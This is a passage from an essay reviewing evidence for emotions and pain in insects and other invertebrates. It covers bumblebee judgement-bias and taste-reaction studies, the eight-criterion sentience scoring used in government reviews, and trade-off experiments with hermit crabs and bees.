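In 2016 Cwyn Solvi, Luigi Baciadonna and Lars Chittka looked for a positive state in bumblebees. They trained 24 bees to enter a cylinder under a card of one colour, on one side of an arena, for a 30% sugar solution. A card of another colour on the opposite side marked plain water. Before the test, half of the bees got an unexpected drop of 60% sugar solution, which filled less than 5% of their stomachs. These bees entered the cylinder sooner than the others when the card was an intermediate colour and in the middle position. The two groups did not differ significantly for the ambiguous cards nearer to either of the trained ones.

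The researchers checked whether the sugar had simply energised the bees. The sugar warmed their bodies, but they didn't fly faster or reach a feeder sooner. They were also no quicker to investigate cards that were entirely new to them. Scientific American's *I'll Bee There for You* described this as the control for a "sugar high", since the effect was limited to colours between the two the bees had learned.

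The sugar also affected the bees' response to a threat. The team held each of 35 bees for three seconds under a padded device that imitated an ambush by a crab spider. Bees that had received the sugar went back to foraging sooner. This is evidence of generalisation, because the same drop of sugar changed behaviour in two different situations.

Fluphenazine, a drug that blocks dopamine, eliminated both effects. Drugs that block octopamine and serotonin did not change how soon the bees returned to foraging. Bees given fluphenazine but no sugar took about as long to recover from the fake attack as bees given neither, so the drug didn't seem to make them more fearful.

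The dopamine result fits an increased motivation to forage at least as well as it fits a good mood. Critics have suggested that the sugar increased this motivation, and in mammals dopamine is closely linked to seeking rewards. A bee with a stronger drive to find food would return to the feeder sooner after an attack, and could be more willing to visit an ambiguous cylinder. *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* (2026) presents both explanations. Its authors include Baciadonna, who worked on the original experiment, and two researchers who had published an early critique of it.

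### Explaining the bias by learning alone

Strang and Muth proposed an explanation that requires neither a mood nor a stronger appetite. When an animal learns that one colour is rewarded and a similar colour isn't, it often responds most strongly to a colour slightly beyond the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this peak shift. It happens because the animal's reluctance to approach the unrewarded colour spreads to similar colours, including those in between. If an unexpected drop of sugar makes that reluctance spread less far, the bee will visit an in-between colour sooner without expecting more reward in general.

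In Strang and Muth's experiments, bees that received sugar responded more to ambiguous colours but less to new ones, which is hard to explain by a general rise in optimism. When Strang and Muth changed the training so that it produced little peak shift, the difference between sugar-fed and other bees disappeared. Baciadonna and colleagues conclude that experimenters need to control for this kind of generalisation before they infer an affective state. The result shows that a particular change in learned responses is enough to produce the bias, but it doesn't rule out a mood, which might itself work by limiting how far reluctance spreads to similar colours.

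Researchers have dealt with some of the other problems by making the animal choose between two rewards. In one experiment, bumblebees learned that blue and green meant high and low rewards in separate chambers, and then saw three intermediate colours. Bees that the experimenters had shaken or briefly trapped chose the high-reward chamber less often than the others. A slow or reluctant bee still has to pick a chamber, so a general drop in activity cannot produce this result. The researchers' models of the choices also suggested that the stressed bees had a lower estimate of the chance of a high reward, the *p* in the inequality.

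A comparable test in fruit flies gave a less clear result. Flies learned to link one odour with sugar and another with an electric shock. After being shaken, they were less likely to approach an equal mixture of the two odours. They also showed a slight, non-significant tendency to avoid the odour linked with sugar, so they may have valued the sugar less. The experimenters tested the flies in groups, so some may have followed others.

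### Can one bee pass its mood to another?

In 2025 Romero-González and colleagues reported in *Science* that positive states can spread between bumblebees. In the experiments, as Mendl describes them, each bee foraged among eight artificial flowers, which were all blue in half of the sessions and all green in the other half. One colour signalled sugar and the other water. On the way to a later session with blue-green flowers, some bees received an unexpected drop of concentrated sugar. These bees were quicker to visit a blue-green flower than bees that had received no drop (24 bees in each group).

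The team repeated this part of the experiment in a T-shaped maze, with 48 bees in each group. One maze colour meant a 50% sugar solution in one arm, and the other colour meant a 30% solution in the other arm. The wrong arm always held water. When the colour was ambiguous, bees that had received the drop of sugar were more likely to choose the arm for the richer reward.

This design helps with the objection about appetite. Suppose for simplicity that a reward's value is proportional to its concentration. A bee should then choose the richer arm when

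50 × p > 30 × (1 − p)

which means when *p* is above 37.5%. If the bee suddenly wanted all sugar twice as much, both sides would double and its choice would stay the same. The drop could still matter if it made 50% sugar seem better relative to 30% sugar, but this is a narrower objection than the original one.

To test whether the sugar's effect could pass from one bee to another, the researchers let a bee spend 30 seconds with another that had just drunk the sugar. The first bee then visited the ambiguous flowers about as quickly as if it had drunk the sugar itself, and faster than bees whose companion had received nothing. This did not happen in the dark, so chemical signals from the companion were not sufficient. It did happen when the bee saw its companion through a long transparent partition, but not through a short one. The researchers suggest that the long partition forced the bees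 to stay close together. Mendl thinks this could be tested by measuring how much time the bees spent near each other in each case.

Mendl finds the experiment's logic convincing and concludes that the second bee was also in a positive affective state. But the bee may instead have learned from meeting a well-fed companion that food was available nearby, which would be a good reason to check an unfamiliar flower. As Mendl describes them, the transfer tests compared how quickly the bees visited flowers, so they lack the safeguard that the T-maze gave the earlier result.

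None of these tests can show whether a mood is felt. Mendl divides affective states into behavioural, neurophysiological, cognitive and conscious components, and says researchers can measure the first three in animals but have to infer the fourth. There is some evidence that one component can change without another in people. In experiments by Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and colleagues, thirsty people who had seen happy faces too briefly to notice them poured and drank more of a fruit drink, yet reported no change in how they felt.

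### Liking and wanting

Much of the work on insects concerns harm, such as whether a bee will put up with heat to get better sugar or whether it will tend an injured antenna. Pleasure is harder to study because an animal may pursue something without enjoying it. Berridge, a neuroscientist, distinguishes "wanting", the motivation to get a reward, from "liking", the reaction to having it. The two usually occur together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette and then hardly enjoy it.

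Play is one possible sign of liking in insects. Bumblebees roll small wooden balls without getting food or a mate in return, and they come to prefer a cue they associate with the balls, which suggests that the rolling is rewarding. But this preference, like the judgement-bias results, could reflect wanting as easily as liking.

For mammals, researchers use a more direct measure called the taste reactivity test. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* traces the test to Steiner's work in the early 1970s, which described the faces infants make at different tastes. Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren adapted it for rats by delivering solutions into the mouth through a tube. Sugar makes a rat stick out its tongue and lick its paws, bitter quinine makes it gape and rub its chin, and water produces neutral movements. To study the brain with this test,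 researchers in the 2026 study *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* injected a drug into a small region, waited 25 minutes, put a millilitre of weak sugar solution into the rat's mouth over one minute, and counted the "liking" movements on video.

Bees have rigid faces, but their mouthparts move freely. In July 2026 Zhou and colleagues published *Bumblebees' orofacial reactions to tastes provide evidence for affective evaluation*, which adapts the same approach to bumblebees. They offered droplets of plain, sweet, salty and bitter water to bees from 18 colonies and filmed their reactions in slow motion. Andrew Barron, a co-author of the study, writes in *Bees 'facial expressions' may be a sign of their inner lives* (2026) that after a bee had finished the sugar water and the pipette had gone, it kept extending and retracting its glossa, the long tongue-like part it drinks with. When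 a bee tasted salty water, it backed away, shook its head and wiped its glossa. Bitter water produced similar reactions.

These might have been fixed responses to particular chemicals. To find out, the team briefly kept bees at 40°C, which dehydrated them without harming them. The bees now responded to the same dilute salty water in the opposite way, drinking it and then making the tongue movements they had previously made after sugar.

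The team also had to separate liking from wanting. Asian Scientist's *Bumblebees Make 'Yum' And 'Eww' Faces, Study Finds* (2026) describes three ways the researchers made sugar less attractive while the bees remained willing to drink it. The researchers also applied chemicals to the bees' bodies. One was anandamide, an endocannabinoid. Endocannabinoids are signalling molecules that increase pleasure reactions to food in mammals. The others were dopamine and octopamine, which are linked to motivation and reward in insects.

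| What the researchers changed | Willingness to drink | Tongue movements afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed some salt into the sugar solution | Bees almost always drank | Rare |
| Tested bees that were nearly full | Bees almost always drank | Rare |
| Offered weak sugar after strong sugar | Bees almost always drank | Rare |
| Applied dopamine or octopamine | More eager for sugar | No increase |
| Applied anandamide | No increase | More than usual |

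The last two rows are the most important. Dopamine and octopamine increased the bees' eagerness but not their tongue movements, while anandamide increased their tongue movements but not their eagerness. If the tongue movements were just a sign of appetite, the two measures should have risen together.

Barron writes that bees treated with anandamide "were not more reactive to sugar", while Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Seem to 'Lick Their Lips' After Sweet Treats* reports that they were less motivated to consume it. If the magazine is right, anandamide pushed liking and wanting in opposite directions, which would separate the two more sharply. The argument requires only the weaker claim that the extra tongue movements did not come from a stronger appetite.

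A 2022 study of honeybees, reported in The Scientist, had already provided evidence of wanting. Dopamine levels were high while bees searched for food and dropped once they had eaten. Levels rose again when the bees danced to tell others where the food was. Zhou and colleagues added a separate measure of liking. Wang Fang (2026), in *蜜蜂拥有内心世界* ("Bees have an inner world"), reports that Jonathan Birch considers theirs the first study to distinguish wanting from liking in bees.

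### From liking to pleasure

Zhou and colleagues have made a good case that the tongue movements reflect an evaluation of the food that depends on what the bee needs. It is harder to say whether that evaluation feels like anything. The researchers whose rat studies inspired the work don't assume that such reactions are felt either. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* uses rhythmic tongue movements to measure liking, but says that sweet tastes typically elicit them "reflexively".

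Older evidence also suggests that such movements don't need most of the brain. In 1978 Grill and Norgren reported that rats still made them after surgery had disconnected the brainstem from the forebrain. These rats also took in less of a sweet solution when they were full than when they were hungry. So a reaction to taste can change with the animal's needs without involving the forebrain. Such a reaction is weak evidence of pleasure unless the brainstem can support feeling on its own, which some researchers think it can. Unlike intact rats, these rats did not learn to reject a taste that had been followed by illness. It would be informative to know whether bees' tongue movements change after that kind of learning.

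Ralph Adolphs, who helped propose the four properties, made a related objection to the bee study. Wang reports that Adolphs called the study important and original and accepted that bees evaluate tastes flexibly, but did not think it showed that they feel pleasure as humans understand it. He pointed out that expressions and emotions can occur without each other, since actors fake expressions and people with facial paralysis still have emotions. He would conclude that bees have their own kind of emotions, which may differ from those of mammals. On Adolphs's functional definition, having an emotion does not require feeling it.

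The researchers' claims vary in strength. According to Smithsonian magazine, they present the behaviour as evidence that bees assign positive or negative value to an experience. Barron told New Scientist that a bee is "experiencing its world", which sounds like a claim about consciousness. In his own article, however, he says the study does not show conclusively that bees feel emotions such as liking and disliking. He calls the tongue movements "subjective to the bee" because they depend on its physiological state, but a hungry worm's willingness to cross copper is subjective in that sense too.

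## The eight criteria for pain and how they are scored

Researchers have studied pain in animals far more than pleasure or any other feeling, so the best-known checklist for sentience mostly covers pain. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021) drew it up for the British government in their *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*. Cephalopods are octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses, and decapods are crabs, lobsters, crayfish and shrimps. Their brains differ so much from ours that the team had to rely partly on behaviour, whereas in mice one can simply look for familiar brain structures.

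The team adapted seven criteria published in 1991 by a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics. They thought some of these were too narrow for invertebrates. One, for example, required receptors for opioids, the family of drugs that includes morphine. They thought others were too easy to meet. An animal could satisfy one by responding to harm roughly as a person would, even if only by reflex. It could arguably satisfy another just by becoming more sensitive after a harmful experience. Even jellyfish and sea anemones, which have no central nervous system, do this.

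The new list has four criteria about the nervous system and four about behaviour.

| Criterion | What satisfies it |
|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | The animal has receptors sensitive to harmful stimuli. |
| 2. Integrative brain regions | It has brain regions that can combine information from different senses. |
| 3. Integrated nociception | Nerve pathways connect its nociceptors to those regions. |
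| 4. Effects of painkillers | Its own signalling chemicals, or drugs such as anaesthetics, painkillers and anti-anxiety drugs, change its response to harm as one would expect if they eased pain or distress. |
| 5. Motivational trade-offs | It weighs harm against reward, flexibly enough to suggest that its brain compares them on a common scale. |
| 6. Flexible self-protection | It tends, guards, grooms or rubs an injury in a way that probably requires representing where on the body the injury is. |
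| 7. Associative learning | It learns to link harm with a neutral stimulus, or learns new ways to avoid harm. |
| 8. Valuing painkillers | When injured, it learns to take a painkiller or anaesthetic, prefers a place that offers one, or puts getting one ahead of needs such as food. |

The same five researchers later proposed a stricter version of the learning criterion in *Animal sentience research* (Crump, Browning and colleagues, 2022), a reply to their critics. The stricter version would exclude the simplest case, in which a single neutral stimulus overlaps in time with the harmful one, because people can probably learn some simple associations unconsciously.

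Laboratory rats meet all eight criteria. Birch and colleagues say that jellyfish and sea anemones do not convincingly meet any, and they take this as a sign that the list is rigorous without being too demanding. The expected results for rats and jellyfish are reassuring, but they aren't an independent check on the list, since nobody knows for certain that jellyfish feel nothing.

### From confidence ratings to grades

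Birch and colleagues rate their confidence that an animal meets each criterion on a scale from "very high" to "no confidence". They then count the criteria rated "high" or "very high" and convert the total into a grade.

| Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|
| 7 or 8 | Very strong |
| 5 or 6 | Strong |
| 3 or 4 | Substantial |
| 2 | Some |
| 0 or 1 | Unknown, or unlikely if good studies show that the other markers are absent |

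True crabs, for example, got high or very high ratings on five criteria (nociceptors, integrative brain regions, the effects of painkillers, self-protection and learning), which counts as "strong" evidence. Hermit crabs belong to a different group, which got high or very high ratings on three. That group's medium rating for trade-offs did not count towards its total.

"Low confidence" that crabs make trade-offs means that the evidence is too thin or too poor to tell, not that crabs probably don't make them. The ratings are easy to misread because the table's caption in the 2021 report describes them as confidence that a criterion "is satisfied", while the report's text defines them as confidence that an animal satisfies *or fails* it.

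A reader of an online summary of a later insect review asked how the scheme would rate rocks. The entomologist Meghan Barrett, who wrote the summary with Chittka and colleagues, replied that if there were excellent evidence that rocks met none of the criteria, their whole row would be green for "very high confidence". Their final grade would then be "unlikely". In the published tables, green always means that an animal meets a criterion, but only because the reviewers never had high confidence that an animal failed one. Crump and colleagues have since published a scale that runs from very high confidence that an animal fails a criterion to very high confidence that it meets it.

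### What painkillers can reveal

One painkiller criterion requires showing that a drug changes an animal's response to harm. This is much easier than meeting the other, which requires showing that an injured animal wants the drug.

A local anaesthetic blocks the signal from an injury on its way to the brain, so it would reduce an animal's response whether or not the animal felt anything. Other drugs make animals less active in general, and experimenters have to rule out this explanation for a weaker response. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine, in *Independence, weight and priority of evidence for sentience* (2022), points out that opiates change how even the roundworm *C. elegans* responds to harm. Crump and colleagues reply that weak evidence can still contribute to a larger case. They also argue that some drug effects are more specific, such as those of anti-anxiety drugs on crayfish given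 electric shocks.

The best-known evidence that an invertebrate values pain relief comes from an octopus experiment that Robyn Crook published in 2021. As the biologist Andrew Crump describes it, octopuses could explore three chambers. They avoided the chamber they had initially preferred after being injected with acetic acid there. Injured octopuses then learned to prefer a chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic, which also silenced nerve activity between the injury and the brain. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* adds that the injured octopuses groomed the injection site, and that octopuses injected with harmless saline did not come to prefer the anaesthetic chamber.

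The experiment lacked an important control group, acid-injected octopuses that went through the same sequence with saline in place of the anaesthetic. Without that group, it is hard to be sure that the preference came from relief provided by the anaesthetic rather than from something else about being moved to a new chamber after an injury.

In 2021, Birch and colleagues had high confidence that octopuses met the criterion for valuing painkillers, and judged that they met seven of the eight criteria. In the same team's updated review, *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026), Schnell, Browning and colleagues judge that octopuses meet six. The missing control may partly explain the change.

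In the one comparable test in bees, researchers gave injured and uninjured honeybees a choice between sugar solution and sugar solution with morphine, as Elwood (2023) recounts in *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*. The injured bees ate more overall but showed no greater preference for morphine. This is evidence against pain only if morphine relieves pain in bees, and it may not. Elwood notes that there is no evidence that insects have receptors for it, and Faunalytics' *It's Time To Stop Assuming That Insects Don't Feel Pain* reports that insects lack opioid receptors.

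### How the insects scored

Gibbons, Crump and colleagues applied the eight criteria to six orders of insects in *Can insects feel pain?* (2022), drawing on more than 300 studies. Adult flies and mosquitoes met six criteria, as did adult cockroaches and termites. The table below compares the insects with the other invertebrates scored on the same list.

| Adult animals | Criteria met in the 2021 and 2022 reviews | Criteria met after later work |
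|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | 6 |
| Flies and mosquitoes | 6 | no new score |
| Cockroaches and termites | 6 | no new score |
| True crabs | 5 | no new score |
| Bees, wasps and ants | 4 | 5 |
| Cuttlefish | 4 | 6 |
| Squid | 4 | 5 |
| Butterflies and moths | 3 or 4 | no new score |
| Crickets and grasshoppers | 3 or 4 | no new score |
| Beetles | 2 | no new score |
| Nautiluses | 1 | 1 |

Flies therefore scored higher than true crabs, which British law already recognises as sentient. That doesn't make flies more likely than crabs to feel pain, because fruit flies are among the most studied animals in biology and researchers have had more chances to find evidence that they meet the criteria. Crump attributes the beetles' low score to a shortage of relevant studies, and Gibbons and colleagues found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion.

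These scores are also broad generalisations. Barrett and colleagues say that most of the data for each order came from only one or two species. There is no obvious alternative, since biologists have described about a million insect species, and they generalise about mammals in the same way, often from rats. But the claim that beetles meet two criteria rests on a small number of studies of a very small share of beetles.

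The grades aren't completely stable either. Squid meet five criteria, which counted as "strong" evidence under the 2021 rule, but *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* describes the evidence as "substantial".

### Bumblebees and a hot soldering iron

Sceptics about insect pain have often cited reports that insects ignore their injuries and go on walking, feeding and mating. These reports were anecdotal, as were contrary ones, such as descriptions of cockroaches grooming a punctured abdomen. In *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024) measured how the bees responded.

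Researchers took 82 bumblebees from seven colonies and held each one still with a sponge. They touched one antenna of each of 30 bees for five seconds with a soldering iron heated to 65°C. Another 28 bees received the same touch from an unheated iron, and 24 received no touch. The researchers then filmed each bee for 25 minutes, and four people who didn't know which treatment a bee had received timed how long it groomed each antenna.

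In the first two minutes, bees touched on one antenna with the hot iron groomed that antenna for an average of 6.7 seconds and the other for 0.8 seconds. Bees touched with the unheated iron groomed the touched antenna for 1.2 seconds and the other for 0.6, which was not a significant difference. So the bees seemed to be responding specifically to the heat, and they directed their grooming to the heated antenna.

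The effect of heat was brief. Over the full 25 minutes, bees groomed the touched antenna much more than the other one (18 seconds against 2), but the heat of the iron made no significant difference. The researchers also analysed nine shorter periods, some overlapping. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, heat had a significant effect only in the first two minutes. They had reason to expect an early effect, because crabs and prawns groom an injury mainly in the first few minutes. However, individual bees varied widely, and it would be good for another laboratory to repeat the experiment with that two-minute period chosen in advance.

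This behaviour might be a reflex. In old experiments, frogs and dogs with severed spinal cords still moved their legs roughly towards a harmful stimulus. Gibbons and colleagues reply that those movements were not aimed precisely at the site, and that the bees' behaviour must involve the brain because the antennae send their signals straight there. The second point does little to rule out a reflex, because a person's eye also sends its signals to the brain, yet people blink by reflex when something touches it. It would be better evidence if bees adjusted their grooming to circumstances, for example by delaying it when a predator is near.

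The researchers also note that touching an injury eases pain in people. In one experiment, self-touch reduced the painful heat people felt from an illusion that involved no harmful stimulus. This makes it plausible that an animal in pain would groom the sore spot, but grooming could also have evolved simply to clean a damaged antenna.

Bees, wasps and ants had already met the criteria for nociceptors, integrative brain regions, trade-offs and learning. Gibbons and colleagues conclude that this insect order now meets a fifth criterion and might count as having "strong" evidence of pain. The possible upgrade for the whole order is based on a few seconds of extra grooming in one species of bumblebee.

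### Animals that nobody has tested

Elwood reviewed arthropods, the group that includes insects, crustaceans and spiders, without giving any scores. He starts from what pain is for. If it evolved to limit the damage from a wound, it should change behaviour for long enough to help the animal recover and avoid further harm. He therefore looks for six kinds of behaviour:

- quick learning to avoid harm, which includes learning to prefer painkillers
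- anxiety and reluctance to take risks
- long-term changes that associative learning does not easily explain
- trade-offs between avoiding harm and other needs
- rubbing an injury, or limping
- autotomy, which means shedding a damaged limb

Elwood treats nociceptors and brain regions as secondary. He argues that an animal that weighs harm against food must have some mechanism for combining the two, whether or not anyone has traced the nerves. The bees, for example, had met the criterion for trade-offs before the 2024 experiment but not the one for nerve pathways from nociceptors to integrative brain regions, even though their trade-offs would seem to require some such connection.

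Crustaceans and insects provide some evidence for all six behaviours, though none for a preference for painkillers. Some effects last a long time. Hermit crabs given electric shocks inside their shells were still unusually keen to change shells a day later. Fruit flies that had lost a leg tried to escape from a 38°C surface more often than intact flies did, but only between 5 and 21 days after the injury. The evidence on wound care in crustaceans is also more varied than the grooming result in bees. Edible crabs that had lost a claw held the remaining one over the wound when competing with other crabs, and shore crabs with an irritant injected into a claw rubbed it and used it less for walking.

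The evidence for spiders is thinner. They can learn to avoid heat and electric shock, and they sometimes shed a leg after a venomous bite. In one experiment, researchers injected individual components of bee venom into spiders' legs. Four of the six components that hurt people made spiders shed the leg, and none of the three that don't hurt people did. This suggests that spiders and people detect some of the same chemicals as harmful, but such detection is nociception, which can occur without pain. Elwood says it is still unclear whether crabs shed limbs by decision or by reflex, and the same doubt applies to spiders.

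There is hardly any evidence about pain in other arthropods. Elwood found no studies suggesting pain in centipedes except reports that they shed legs, and none supporting any of his criteria in millipedes or horseshoe crabs. The lack of research on horseshoe crabs is surprising and unfortunate, because companies collect their blood to test vaccines and medicines for contamination.

A criterion counts against sentience only if an animal has been tested and failed it, but a failed criterion can look untested in the published literature because journals are less likely to publish negative results. Crump and colleagues acknowledge that this may be one reason why no cephalopod, decapod or insect has clearly failed a criterion, although they would also expect this pattern if the animals were sentient. If some laboratories have looked for wound care in beetles, found none and not published the result,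 then the literature is missing some evidence against sentience in beetles.

### Adding the criteria together

Counting criteria makes sense only if each one adds new evidence. Take the earlier example, in which an animal has a 10% chance of being sentient and a marker occurs in 60% of sentient species and 20% of non-sentient ones. Finding the marker triples the odds. Now suppose the animal has three markers like this, and that they are independent: among sentient species, having one makes it no more likely that a species has the others, and the same is true among non-sentient species. Then each marker triples the odds again:

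1 to 9 → 3 to 9 → 9 to 9 → 27 to 9

The probability of sentience goes from 10% to 25%, then 50%, then 75%.

If the three markers are all signs of one underlying ability, a species with the first marker will always have the other two, so finding them provides no new information. Of 1,000 species, 60 sentient and 180 non-sentient ones have all three markers, so the probability that a species with all three is sentient stays at 25%.

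Real markers usually fall in between. Suppose that, among species with the first marker, 90% of the sentient ones and 60% of the others also have the second. The second marker then multiplies the odds of sentience by only 1.5, raising the probability from 25% to 33% rather than to 50%.

Some of the eight criteria overlap. An animal with nerve pathways from nociceptors to integrative brain regions must have both, so one good anatomical study could show that it meets three criteria. A drug that an injured animal seeks out for relief must also affect its response to injury, which links the two painkiller criteria. In the foreword to the 2021 report, the psychologist Nicola Clayton wondered whether these two tend to go together.

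Irvine's criticism centres on this kind of dependence, and she asks which criteria matter most. Crump and colleagues accept that the criteria are not fully independent, but they still want to include basic requirements for pain, such as nociceptors, alongside the behaviour that depends on them. They also prefer a long list because researchers have barely studied many invertebrates, and a longer list makes it more likely that someone has tested at least one item. They did merge some obvious duplicates. An earlier list by other researchers had separate entries for taking painkillers and for accepting a disadvantage to get them, and the eighth criterion now covers both.

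Their main argument for counting several criteria is that a non-sentient animal might well evolve an unconscious way of doing any one of these things, but is less likely to do so for all of them. This is reasonable if each ability needs its own mechanism. But if a single unconscious mechanism can produce trade-offs, wound care and avoidance learning, evolution only had to produce it once, and the three behaviours are much closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

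Some critics have suggested giving the criteria numerical weights. Birch and colleagues agree that valuing painkillers is much stronger evidence than having nociceptors. Crump and colleagues say that nobody knows how much stronger, and that experts disagree about which criteria matter most, so they prefer to count the criteria that are met and discuss their strength in words. But a count also uses weights, since each criterion adds one to the total. Elwood cites the same disagreement over weights as a reason not to calculate a total.

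### Does the roundworm have "substantial" evidence of pain?

*C. elegans* has nociceptors, can learn by association, and makes at least simple trade-offs. *The conscious nematode* points out that if researchers are highly confident that the worm meets even three of the criteria, the 2021 rule counts this as "substantial" evidence of sentience.

Irvine thinks the worm probably isn't sentient, partly because it fails other criteria. According to Barrett, one of these is the criterion for integrative brain regions. Barrett adds that this reflects evidence that the worm lacks such regions, rather than a gap in the research, because biologists have mapped its whole nervous system. Irvine used the worm as a contrast case in an earlier paper, *Developing Valid Behavioural Indicators of Animal Pain*, to argue that common behavioural signs of pain are much weaker evidence than researchers tend to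 assume.

Crump and colleagues reply that their grades are a rule of thumb, that anyone can depart from them by giving a reason, and that the worm's failures may be such a reason. This is fair, but it exposes a weakness in the grading rule. Above the lowest grade, an animal that meets three criteria and fails five gets the same label as one that meets three and has never been tested for the other five.

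In the illustrative calculation, 40% of sentient species and 80% of non-sentient ones lack any given marker, so finding that an animal lacks one halves the odds that it is sentient. An animal that has three independent markers and has never been tested for the other five has a 75% chance of being sentient. If good studies show that it lacks all five, the probability falls to about 9%, slightly below what it was before any markers were tested.

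The failures may overlap too. An animal without integrative brain regions cannot have nerve pathways leading to them, so lacking both is not two independent pieces of evidence against the worm feeling pain. Passing a criterion can also mean different things in different animals. Brown and Birch, in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of pain*, argue that the worm's simple trade-offs do not discredit trade-offs in general as evidence of pain, because the kind of trade-off and the nerve circuits behind it both matter.

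The worm's failure on the criterion for integrative brain regions is also debatable. A hungry worm that crosses copper to reach food must combine at least two kinds of chemical information with its hunger, even if it has no specialised region for this. Another commentator, Mark Briffa, has questioned whether sentience needs a single brain structure to integrate information, or whether a more spread-out network of nerves could do it. Crump and colleagues say they might broaden the criterion if research linked that kind of integration to the behavioural markers. The worm might then meet this criterion, which would be its fourth.

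## Trade-offs between reward and harm

Much of the argument about the roundworm concerns the fifth criterion, motivational trade-offs between harm and reward. Unlike most of the others, this criterion comes with a theory of what feeling is for. But some animals that seem to meet it have very few neurons.

### Pleasure as a common currency

The theory comes from the physiologist Michel Cabanac. A cold, thirsty and tired animal has to decide what to do first, but there is no obvious common scale for comparing degrees of cold, millilitres of water and minutes of rest. In *Pleasure* (1991), Cabanac argued that pleasure provides one.

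He started with single needs. Warmth feels pleasant to someone who is chilled and unpleasant to someone who is overheated, and a flavour that delights a hungry person can leave a full one indifferent. Pleasure therefore already tracks what the body needs. Cabanac proposed that it also settles conflicts between needs, by simple addition. Suppose that eating would raise an animal's pleasure from food from *a* to *A*, while walking through the cold to get there would lower its thermal comfort from *B* to *b*. The animal would never walk into the cold for its own sake, but it will do so to eat if

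A + b > a + B

The animal goes if it gains more from the food (*A* − *a*) than it loses from the cold (*B* − *b*).

Cabanac could test this in people because they can say how they feel. Volunteers in swimsuits walked on a treadmill in a climate chamber, at temperatures from 5°C to 25°C and on slopes from level to 24%. They rated the pleasantness of the temperature and of the exercise separately. In other sessions, the experimenters fixed either the slope or the temperature and let the volunteers adjust the other. The volunteers chose cold air when the slope was steep and a steep slope when the air was cold. They chose combinations of slope and temperature for which their two earlier ratings added up to a pleasant total.

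*When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) describes an experiment in which Balasko and Cabanac measured how much rats drank, since rats can't give ratings. Thirsty rats had to go through a tunnel to reach a drink, and the experimenters varied the tunnel's temperature and the drink's sweetness. Each increase in warmth or sweetness led the rats to drink a little more. From these results, Balasko and Cabanac could predict how much a rat would drink at a combination they had not tried. Much earlier studies, which used electric shocks to put rats off eating, had found a more abrupt change, with one motive overriding the other at a certain point.

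The smooth pattern is good evidence that the rats weighed cold against sweetness, but weaker evidence that they did so by comparing feelings. Even on the treadmill, people's ratings would match their choices if both came from a comparison in the brain that they did not feel. The common scale also need not be pleasure. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, points out that researchers have proposed a wide variety of candidates, including biological fitness.

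Weir explains in *What It's Like To Be A Worm* that Cabanac came to think sentience evolved to make trade-offs possible and first appeared in the common ancestors of mammals, birds and reptiles. But goldfish, trout and some invertebrates make trade-offs too, so either sentience is older than Cabanac thought or trade-offs don't require it.

### Hermit crabs and electric shocks

A hermit crab lives in an empty snail shell and normally leaves it only to move into another. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) reviews experiments in which Elwood and his colleagues gave crabs electric shocks inside their shells. In one experiment, some crabs were in shells of a species they like, and others were in shells of a species they like less. The experimenters gave a shock every two seconds and raised the voltage each time. Most crabs eventually got out, at an average of 17.7 volts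 from the preferred shells and 15.0 volts from the others.

Another experiment added the smell of a predator. The shocks began at one volt and rose by a volt every ten seconds, up to 25 volts. Of the crabs that could smell a predator, 41% left their shells, compared with 80% of those that smelled a harmless animal and 95% of those in plain water. Elwood reports no difference between the groups in the voltage at which crabs left, whereas Brown and Birch write that the predator's smell raised it. Both could be right if the average covers only crabs that left, because it then omits those that stayed in their shells even at 25 volts, and more crabs stayed when they smelled a predator.

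Elwood argues that these responses cannot be reflexes because a reflex would not depend on shell quality or the smell of the water. That is true of a fixed reflex, but a reflex with an adjustable threshold could depend on both. For example, being in a good shell could dampen the escape response enough to raise the voltage needed to trigger it by about three volts.

The better argument is that a crab uses many kinds of information to judge a shell. Brown and Birch list the shell's size, weight and fit, how well its colour hides the crab, and whether local predators crush shells or peel them open. How the crab combines sight, touch and memory also depends on whether it is inside the shell or looking at it from outside. Any signal that adjusted the escape response would have to reflect much of this information.

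The shocks also changed what crabs did next. Some crabs stayed in their shells through ten weak shocks. When experimenters offered them an empty shell 20 seconds after the last shock, these crabs approached it sooner than unshocked crabs did, probed it less with their claws and were more likely to move in. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* adds that learning by association couldn't explain this, since the crabs had had no earlier chance to change shells after a shock. The shocks must have altered their motivation. Elwood nevertheless says that none of these studies proves pain.

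### Bumblebees and heated feeders

The hermit crabs that left their shells were responding to shocks as they happened. Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, tested whether bees would also weigh a harm they remembered. They let 41 foragers, one at a time, into an arena with two pink feeders and two yellow ones. For each bee, the two feeders of one colour always held a 40% sugar solution. The other two held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the bee's group. All four feeders were at room temperature in the first stage. In the second, the researchers heated the pair that always held 40% to 55°C.

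When every feeder held 40% sugar, the bees took half of their feeds from the first colour while it was cool and 30% once it was hot, so the heat deterred them. They used the hot feeders more when the cool ones offered weaker sugar. Bees favour the 40% feeders less as the alternative gets sweeter even without heat, but this decline was steeper when the 40% feeders were hot, which is the evidence for a trade-off. The difference was only narrowly significant (p = 0.039, with 32 bees in the analysis), so the experiment is worth repeating in another laboratory.

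Every bee went through the cool stage first, so extra experience could have contributed to the change. But experience should have strengthened the bees' preference for the feeders with better sugar, and they used those feeders less in the second stage.

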